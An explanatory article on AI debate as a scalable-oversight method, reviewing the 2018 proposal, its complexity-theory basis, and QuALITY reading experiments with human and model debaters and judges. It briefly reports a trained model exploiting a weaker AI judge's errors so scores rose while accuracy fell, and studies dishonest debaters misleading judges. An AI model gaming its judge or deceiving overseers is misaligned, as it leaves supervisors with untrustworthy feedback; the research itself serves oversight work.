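# Can multi-round debate between AI models settle hard questions, and what would failure show?

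## How AI debate works, and why more rounds should help

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer. Two copies of a capable model argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the copy that persuades the judge earns a reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described the idea at OpenAI in 2018. Other groups have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code and science questions, with mixed success. In 2022, after short debates had failed to help people with hard reading questions, Christiano predicted that multi-round debates would succeed.

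Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they score highly. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people cannot, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Replacing people with an AI judge, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's systematic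 errors.

Social science research can be harder to check than mathematics, which has answers that someone can look up. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent should not compute hundreds of statistics about subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, but its instructions may never say so. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the finished paper and its code directly. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system when the supervisor lacks the time or skill to check its work.

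### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) defined debate as a zero-sum game between two AI debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The debaters improve by playing against each other repeatedly, much as Go programs do. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

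In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater (the honest one) and an incorrect answer to the other (the dishonest one).

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true of a given kind of question, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both toward the truth. Irving and his coauthors said that this is an empirical question and that the claim could hold in some settings and fail in others.

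Their informal example is about choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's best guess changes with each statement. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without hearing about the passport, and one who stopped a statement later would have ruled Bali out for a bad reason. A full case for either destination would be a large tree of points and counterpoints, covering things like beaches, prices and weather. The debate follows a single path down that tree, as each debater steers toward the weakest part of the other's case. This works only if the judge accepts the unusual rule that refuting one of the opponent's claims is enough to win, however good the others sounded.

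The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment without language. Two search algorithms acted as debaters. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. Shown six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. In those debates, the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could instead win through any mistake by the judge, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

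Some researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that those methods have no judge to convince.

### Hard questions and fair comparisons

In debate, a hard question is one that the judge cannot answer reliably alone but the debaters can. Experimenters produce such questions in two main ways. They can let the debaters read something that the judge cannot, such as the story a question is about, which creates an information gap. Or they can show everyone the same material and pick a judge who is worse at reasoning about it, which creates a capability gap. The information gap is easier to arrange, and Irving and his coauthors suggested it as a substitute at a time when few models outperformed people at anything worth debating. Results from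 one kind of gap may not carry over to the other.

To tell whether a debate helped, we need to know how the judge would have done without it. The simplest comparison is to give the judge only the question and the two candidate answers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and anything above that reflects what the judge already knew or could work out.

A more demanding comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half of the time and the incorrect one otherwise. They meant this as a worst-case stand-in for training on human feedback, where a person also deals with a single expert who may be misleading them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suspect that consultancy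 is too easy to beat because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer so often. They also ran open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy, which is closer still to debate. The judge gets a case for each answer, but the advocates never see each other's arguments. If debate does better than double consultancy, the improvement comes from rebuttal, since the judge hears both sides in both setups.

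The informed expert, a judge who can read the source material, is at the top of the scale. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured the whole range on questions about science-fiction stories. Model judges who could not see the story chose correctly 48% of the time alone, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. A model judge with the full story reached 92.5%.

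Debate beat its baselines by a wide margin in that experiment, but the judge was still wrong about one time in four. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people recruited to judge debates on unfamiliar science and technology went from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, which is a real improvement but still a poor basis for trusting any particular verdict.

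How much accuracy is enough depends on the use. For Kenton and colleagues (2024), strong evidence would be a clear advantage over the judge alone and, on reading tasks, parity with a judge who has the article. Their own results fell short of that. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that a debate-trained system would have to err in no more than a known, small fraction of cases, and that its developer would have to show that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm where the system is used. A percentage-point gain over consultancy does not establish either condition.

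### A disputed total

Suppose two debaters have a list of 1,024 numbers that add up to 50,000. The judge has time to look up one entry. Alice says the total is 50,100 and Bob says it is 50,000.

If each debater gets only one speech, the judge hears two unsupported totals. Alice can accurately quote some large entries and Bob some small ones, but the judge still can't work out the sum from them.

Now change the rules. In each round Alice must split the disputed block of numbers into two halves and state a subtotal for each, and her subtotals must add up to the figure she has already given for the block. Bob then picks the half that he says is wrong, and that half becomes the new disputed block. One possible course of the debate looks like this:

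| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's figure | Alice's two subtotals | True subtotals | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 50,100 | 24,000 and 26,100 | 24,000 and 26,000 | second half |
| 2 | 512 | 26,100 | 13,500 and 12,600 | 13,500 and 12,500 | second half |
| 3 | 256 | 12,600 | 6,400 and 6,200 | 6,300 and 6,200 | first half |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2 | 189 | 31 and 158 | 31 and 58 | second number |

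After ten rounds a single number remains. Alice has committed herself to 158, the judge looks it up, finds 58, and Bob wins.

If Alice's figure for a block is wrong, at least one of its subtotals must be wrong too, because they have to add up to that figure. She can spread the error over both halves, but that gives Bob two false claims to choose from. If her original total is right, she can give true subtotals at every step, and Bob loses because he ends up disputing a correct entry. Whichever side is honest can therefore force a win. The judge only has to do ten small additions, to confirm that the subtotals match, and look up one entry.

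With fewer rounds, the judge has to do more of the work. The judge would have two numbers left to add after nine rounds, 32 after five, and 512 after one. Each extra round doubles the length of the list the same judge can handle, so thirty rounds are enough for more than a billion numbers.

Irving and his coauthors used this halving game for a harder task, counting the primes below a very large number. At the end, the judge tests whether one number is prime. The same kind of search is also used outside AI. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a referee settles a dispute between two parties over the result of a long computation by narrowing the disagreement to one step and running only that step.

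One very long speech and one short objection can replace many rounds. Alice could write out all 1,023 additions at once, and Bob could reply by pointing to a single wrong line. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement, which they call cross-examination, in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They prove that for a computation of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate. But Alice must then produce the whole computation and Bob must search it, and experiments with language models tend to keep speeches short. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words at a time, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100. Under limits like these, a debater cannot lay out a long argument at once and needs further rounds to reach the part that matters.

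### From NP to PSPACE

The general form of this argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this form, the judge is an efficient algorithm *H*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*.

With no debaters, the judge can settle only the problems that it can solve itself. This is the class P. Let Alice make one statement *x*, and the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts." These are the problems in NP, whose solutions may be slow to find but are quick to check, as with a large sudoku. Let Bob reply with a statement *y*, and the form becomes

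∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

or in words: there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge sides with Alice. A third statement puts another "there is a move" at the end, a fourth another "for every reply," and so on. Each addition takes the judge one level up what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. They believe, though they have not proved, that every level contains problems that the one below does not.

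If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on turns, and counting exponentially many objects when each is easy to check. The prime-counting game is an example, since the judge could never get through the list, but the number of rounds grows only with the number of digits. The underlying mathematics is older than AI debate. Li and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and coauthors on "alternating" computing machines.

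### What the result assumes

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and list what it leaves out. The theorem describes ideal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. In the list example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. If Alice hides her whole error in one entry and Bob picks halves at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending on that entry, no better than if the judge had checked one entry at random at the start. Real debaters have limits, and one may be sure that an argument is false but unable to find the flaw.

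The theorem also gives the judge very little to do and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The judge only has to look up an entry in a list, which is hard to get wrong. A debate about a story or a policy might instead end with the judge deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic or a source is trustworthy, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The 2018 paper supposes that debate works if the judge is above some threshold of competence, but leaves open whether people are above it. The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence that the judge finally checks, which is why experiments using stories the judge can't read often mark which quotations are genuine.

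Some questions are also hard to split into parts. When subtotals add up to a total, an error in the total must show up in one of the subtotals. But whether a character in a story resents her brother may depend on a dozen faint hints, none decisive and some repeating each other. Irving and his coauthors thought that a debater could summarize such evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but they were not sure that this gives the right answer when the pieces of evidence do not simply add up.

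In most experiments with language models, no rule requires debaters to split anything. A second or third round lets each side answer the other, but either may repeat itself instead. The effect of extra rounds has varied. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates about code and logic puzzles and measured no change in the judge's performance. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, the model exploited a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness.

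## One and two rounds on hard reading questions, and Christiano's prediction

In 2022 a research group at New York University tested whether short debates help people answer hard questions about stories. The group reported on one round of arguments in April and on two rounds in October, and the arguments did not make judges more accurate in either study. Christiano made his prediction between the two reports, in reply to a post about the one-round result.

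### Questions about long stories

Both studies drew on QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. To make it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (*QuALITY*, 2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four answer options.

They wanted questions that were clear to someone who had read the text and hard for someone who had skimmed it, so they ran two checks. In the first, readers had unlimited time, and the researchers threw out any question that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. In the second, five other people per question saw the text for 40 seconds, long enough to search for a keyword, and then had five seconds to answer. Questions that most of these five got wrong went into a "hard" subset, about half of the total. New readers without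 a time limit later answered a sample, and their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on the hard questions.

This suits debate research because the experimenters know the answer and can control the size of the information gap. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the general design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and call it sandwiching after a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. People who lack some skill or knowledge try to get reliable answers out of a model that has it, and experts take no part until they grade the result at the end. Real experts are expensive to hire, but with a story, reading time can take the place of expertise, because someone who has spent 20 minutes on it knows material that someone who has had 90 seconds doesn't.

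The debaters in both studies were people. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested answered only 55.4% of the questions correctly, so it would have made a poor debater. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91.2% correctly when given the full texts, so the questions are now hard only for a judge who hasn't read the story.

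### One round

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the one-round study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They reduced the choices for each question to the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read the stories and argued for whichever answer they were given. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story ("snippets"). Each time a judge picked a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

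The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They had 90 seconds with the full story on the screen, either alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best decoy. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

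These figures need careful interpretation because selecting evidence is part of debating, and the debaters chose the quotations, including the ones that supported wrong answers. Judges who saw the full debate did 1 to 5 percentage points better than judges with only the story, depending on the type of question, but the prose around the quotations didn't help.

Many judges had stopped trusting that prose. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. Judges also slightly favored longer arguments. Adding ten words to an argument raised its answer's chance of being picked by 1.2 percentage points, although honest and dishonest arguments were about the same length.

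In one published example, a single round gave the honest writer no opportunity to point out a flaw in the dishonest writer's evidence. The question asks what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot who is retiring. The correct answer is that Si didn't realize he would be a celebrity at a fashionable bar. The wrong one is his "quaint behavior" at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The honest writer quotes the scene in the bar, where a woman recognizes Si's space pin. The dishonest writer quotes passages in which Si wants only a modest income and would have liked something more useful than a watch. Both sets of quotations are genuine and suggest a modest man, but the dishonest writer's quotations describe what Si wanted rather than how he behaved at the banquet.

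Parrish and her coauthors collected the two arguments independently, and suggested that debate might need several turns so that each side could attack weaknesses in the other's case.

### Two rounds

For the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers to answer the existing arguments. In each counter-argument, the writer rebutted one of the two opening arguments and could add new quotations.

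They also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers, running a pilot, and keeping the 16 who performed best. These judges could consult the story and had up to five minutes per judgment. They gave one judgment after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the quotations but without the arguments' prose.

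Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Abstention matters because a supervisor who knows when a debate has settled nothing is much safer than one who always picks a side. The researchers tried two bonus schemes. Under the simple scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The other scheme raised that threshold to 75%. The results for the second judgment were as follows, with a last column that leaves out the abstentions:

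| Bonus scheme | Judges saw the story and | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstaining encouraged | quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstaining encouraged | quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

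Under the simple scheme, judges who read the debate did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments, the second round nor the bonus scheme had a significant effect. With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

The rebuttals seem to have added very little. When judges were encouraged to abstain, those who read the arguments went from 60.6% correct on their first judgment to 64.7% on their second. Judges who saw only quotations also improved, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so most of the gain probably came from extra quotations and a second look at the story.

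Bad writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers reread four of the stories and rated the arguments about them on a ten-point scale, based on whether they could think of a more convincing one. Every type of argument averaged above 7. They also found that 90% of the honest counter-arguments and 85% of the dishonest ones clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

### The alien ship

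One question in the two-round study was "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" In the story, a ship run by a machine has trapped a group of people, and a man called Kane is threatening the ship. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The answers differ only in the recipients, who are the ship's masters in the correct answer and the bounty hunters pursuing the passengers in the wrong one.

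The honest writer quotes the machine begging Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. This writer adds that the machine gives in once Kane threatens to kill everyone, and that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer quotes the same line about displeased masters, but argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

In the second round, the dishonest side calls the honest argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and quotes a description of the passengers as "rabbits in a snare". The honest side repeats that there are no bounty hunters in the story. It also quotes the best evidence so far, the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you."

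The debate ends there, so the dishonest debater never has to answer that last quotation, which gives the masters a motive that doesn't fit bounty hunters. Nobody points out that a trap is consistent with either answer. The judge has to notice both points without help, though a third round would have given the honest debater a chance to make them. The claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters is easier to check, since the judge could search the text for the word. But a judge who had read only the answer options would also have had reason to run that search.

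Some other questions asked for interpretation, such as a story's mood, so both answers could be defended and one was only better or more complete. The researchers suspected that these questions made reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. They thought the dishonest writer was at a strong disadvantage on questions with one plainly false answer, but they did not report the judges' accuracy separately for the two kinds.

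### What Christiano predicted

Sam Bowman, whose group ran both studies, announced the one-round result in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Bowman took it as "a very slight update" toward thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He added that readers probably shouldn't change their view of debate unless they cared about this exact setup.

Christiano replied that he "strongly suspect[ed] that multi-turn debates could handle these questions". If they couldn't, he would regard it as "a pretty significant update about debate / the nature of human reasoning / etc". He thought the debates might "have to get pretty complicated", and he found it "quite plausible that it will be easier to get something else to work".

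Bowman and Christiano were assessing different outcomes, so their views are compatible. Failure after one round barely weakens the case for debate, since neither side has had a chance to answer the other, but failure after many rounds would be more troubling. People who have read these stories get about 90% of the answers right, so they evidently know something that settles most of the questions. If long debates still couldn't convey this to a judge, either the debate rules are flawed or people can't put much of what they know into arguments. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story herself, was more pessimistic in the same thread.

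Christiano's prediction is vague in places. He gave no number of rounds and no accuracy that would count as handling the questions, though the careful readers' 90% is a natural target. His remark about complicated debates also means that the failure of any particular format wouldn't refute the prediction. The two-round result, which came out six months later, is only weak evidence against it. In the game with the disputed total, two rounds would still leave the judge with 256 of the 1,024 numbers to add up.

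After the second null result, Bowman wrote in the same thread that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", at least under tight limits on time and discussion, and that it was looking for other settings. Christiano, by contrast, had thought the dataset was close enough to the real problem that doing "whatever it takes" to solve it would probably be interesting.

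### An easier method

The last part of Christiano's reply, that something else might be easier, soon gained some support. In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a QuALITY story and a chat assistant that had the whole text. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and nobody argued against it.

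On their own, they answered 48.6% of the questions correctly. With the assistant they reached 76.8%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 86.0%. The model alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% when it reasoned step by step and the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts. These questions had four options instead of two, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the debates, but the improvement was far larger than any in the debate studies.

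However, it came under easier conditions than those debate is meant for. The assistant made mistakes, but it had no incentive to defend a wrong answer. Participants were also told the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning worked. Even under these conditions, the answers with the highest confidence in the group vote were wrong 12% of the time. The results come from only four people, who answered 100 questions each.

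### How much the null results can bear

Michael and colleagues later ran longer debates on the same dataset at the same university, and offered three reasons why the 2022 studies might have failed.

One explanation is that the debates were too short to discourage misleading arguments. Writers knew that nobody would answer their counter-arguments, so a misleading one carried little risk. A debater who may always face another round has more reason to avoid claims that the opponent can expose. The exchange about bounty hunters fits this explanation, but one example can't show how often this happened.

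The judges also couldn't ask questions. Bowman wrote in the 2022 thread that one-round debate would need an extremely careful judge, and that several rounds should be more forgiving if the judge could influence them. The chat experiment gives this some indirect support, since one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant a question, request a quotation that contained the answer, and check it. Judges in the debate studies could look up whatever the writers had quoted, but couldn't ask for missing evidence.

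Michael and his coauthors also suspected that the judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. A fast reader can cover a lot in five minutes. In the chat experiment, one participant scored 89% without any help, and the researchers excluded that person's results because the gap in knowledge had disappeared. The two-round study may have made the problem worse, since its judges were selected for doing best in the pilot after seeing the story. That favors people who can find answers in a text quickly.

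Skimming can't be the whole explanation, though. In the one-round study, the quotations raised accuracy even when judges had the story on the screen, so judges could still learn from material the debaters supplied. Their accuracy was also well below the careful readers' 90%, so the arguments could have helped, but they didn't. That is fair evidence that a few hundred characters of persuasive writing, with at most one reply, add little to well-chosen quotations. It is much weaker evidence about debates in which a claim has to survive repeated questioning.

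QuALITY also limits how long a debate can usefully run. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman pointed out that debaters quote from the story in every turn, so in a long enough debate they will quote all of it. The judge can then read the story and ignore the debate. With three quotations of 250 characters per side in each round, as in the one-round study, two debaters could quote all of a typical story of about 28,000 characters in 19 rounds. The dataset can therefore test several rounds of debate, but not the very long exchanges that Christiano thought might be necessary. Even several rounds make a poor test if the judge can skim the story from the start, so Michael and colleagues withheld it from their judges.

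## Several rounds over a story the judge cannot read

Two later studies used the same dataset but hid the story from the judge, who saw only the debate and whatever the debaters quoted. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, experienced human debaters argued, and human judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, language models argued, and human judges were correct 88% of the time. Careful readers of the stories do only slightly better, so these results are closer to what Christiano predicted than those of any other experiments. It is much less certain whether the extra rounds produced them.

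### Live debates between people

Michael and his coauthors recruited 19 people at New York University, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The questions came from QuALITY's hard subset. The researchers kept only those that earlier readers had said needed more than a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle the others with a single quotation.

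The judge began by giving each answer a probability, usually close to 50%. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns until the judge decided to stop. On each turn the judge could question either debater, ask for evidence or explain what was still unconvincing. A debater's speech could be up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. The website highlighted genuine quotations and listed them beside the debate in the order they appear in the story.

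In pilot runs, the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to stop. Those debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was. Judges also had basic confusions that nobody addressed.

The judge's score for a debate was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1. Leaving aside the charge for rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 when right and −3.32 when wrong. Under this formula, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The charge discourages them from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story. Debaters were scored on the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no charge for length, so a debater who was losing gained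 nothing by giving up early.

The researchers dropped the original 2018 proposal's rule that a judge should decide against any debater caught in a lie. Human debaters sometimes misread a story, and under that rule an honest debater who did so would have lost automatically. Judges instead estimated which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, though they still tended to punish obvious lies.

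For comparison, the same people took part in consultancies. A lone consultant had twice the space per turn, so a round could contain as much text and quotation as a round of debate. The researchers also repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quotation per round | Calibration error | Average score |
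|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.17 | −1.16 |

When people argued, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points and took about two-thirds as many rounds. Judges saved proportionally less reading, because each round of debate contained more text. In a whole debate, the judge saw about 3.5% of the story in quotations, compared with 5.8% in a consultancy.

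Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. It was lowest in human debates, but even there, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. This overconfidence lowered their scores. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would average about −0.63, or roughly −0.75 after the penalty for rounds. The actual average was −0.89, only a little better than the −1 for declaring ignorance at the start. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by declaring ignorance.

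### GPT-4 as debater

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about as accurate in debate as in consultancy. The model was bad at finding evidence. It supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it far lower than the human debaters for engaging with its opponent's arguments.

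GPT-4 was also a less convincing liar than the human consultants, fooling the judge 13% of the time compared with their 40%. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). The researchers suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie, but are left in doubt when an honest consultant argues poorly. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may also have made it worse at lying.

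Michael and his coauthors drew a hopeful conclusion from this. Replacing a weak debater (GPT-4) with a strong one (a person) raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, which is the pattern an overseer of increasingly capable systems would want. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only two levels of skill, and people and GPT-4 differ in many other ways.

### Why judges still erred

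The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and labeled the causes. A verdict could have several causes.

In 46% of the debates that ended in the wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. A third ended too soon, either after one round or right after the judge switched sides, so neither debater could answer the reasoning behind the verdict. About one in eight involved a faulty question.

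Most of these problems look fixable. A rule could require another round after the first one or after a change of mind, and better debaters would find better quotations. The main problem in consultancy is harder to fix. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide it better. But more skill would also help dishonest debaters, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be winning dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

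The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. This is some evidence that careful judging can remove most errors, but it is weakened by the fact that the researchers picked these two after seeing the results.

### Was the result positive?

One critic argued online that the paper was really a negative result, because the error bars were wide and the main comparison, between human debate and human consultancy, only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). The researchers replied that they had expected a difference in this comparison from the beginning. Each debate took around two person-hours, which kept the sample small. They also thought a large effect was unlikely, because a story someone can read in half an hour gives debaters only a modest advantage over a persistent judge.

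The critic has a point about the ten-point difference. The researchers didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, four months after they began collecting debates, so judges had less practice with it and the mix of participants had changed. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still significant, but barely (*p* = 0.049). The evidence that adding an opponent improves on a single adviser was therefore fragile in 2023. The evidence that judges did well overall is much more solid, since people who had never seen the story were right 84% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

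The researchers also had to explain why they had succeeded where the 2022 studies failed. They had removed the fixed length, let judges ask questions and hidden the story all at once, so their data can't separate the effects of these changes. They also used cleaner questions, trained debaters and a different comparison. In the 2022 studies, judges who read arguments did no better than judges who saw the same kind of quotations without the arguments. Michael and his coauthors had no quotations-only condition, so their result is compatible with the finding that arguments add little to well-chosen quotations.

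### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues got much better debates from language models without further training, mainly through best-of-*N* sampling. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, compared each candidate with a stock reply that simply asserted the opposite answer. The candidate with the highest estimated chance of winning went into the debate. The copy making the comparisons didn't know which answer was correct, so it selected only for persuasiveness.

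To test whether greater persuasiveness helps liars as much as honest debaters, the researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, built from four language models, and gave each a chess-style rating. The more persuasive debaters did better on both sides of a question, but they gained more when they defended the correct answer. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

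If this pattern holds generally, a developer could improve debates by rewarding persuasion, without an answer key. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tasks, though it was weaker and less consistent. Both teams used models already trained to be honest, and Khan and his coauthors noticed that some debaters conceded when told to defend a false answer. Their results don't show what would happen with a model that was good at deception and would deceive.

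For the human study, the researchers selected 21 judges from 30 recruits, choosing those who agreed most with one another and gave good explanations. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. On a separate set of questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The advantage over consultancy was again ten points, but the evidence was stronger (*p* = 0.001 in the version without judge questions). The advantage also appeared in smaller experiments that the team ran while developing the method, where judges were 86% to 92% accurate after debates. In the earliest of these, GPT-4 argued without selection for persuasiveness. Human judges can therefore do well even without best-of-16 sampling, and GPT-4's weak results in the 2023 study may have been due more to the prompts,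 questions or judges than to the model.

The gap was larger for model judges, which scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, but part of that gap comes from a weak consultancy baseline. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on both studies, Michael (2024) pointed out that the model judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that always did so would be right 50% of the time. Michael's group later trained a judge that accepted the consultant's answer less often, and debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin.

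### More rounds and more questions

Khan and his coauthors normally ran three rounds, so that a debater could attack the opponent's case in the second and defend its own in the third. They also tested debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with model judges.

Longer debates didn't make the judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as accurately after one or two rounds as after six, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, extra rounds did improve accuracy, perhaps because the judge became less trusting as it asked more questions.

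The researchers suspected that dishonest debaters became more persuasive in longer debates, while honest ones failed to find their best quotations. But the model that selected the arguments rated the dishonest side's candidates as less convincing in each successive round, and the honest side's as more convincing. It isn't clear why this didn't lead to more accurate verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. But when they trained their debaters in 2026, the weaker judge benefited most from an extra round. Models that have only been prompted to debate may be unable to use the extra rounds.

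Letting the judge take part did not improve accuracy either. Human judges who could comment after each round were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. For model judges, taking part slightly reduced accuracy.

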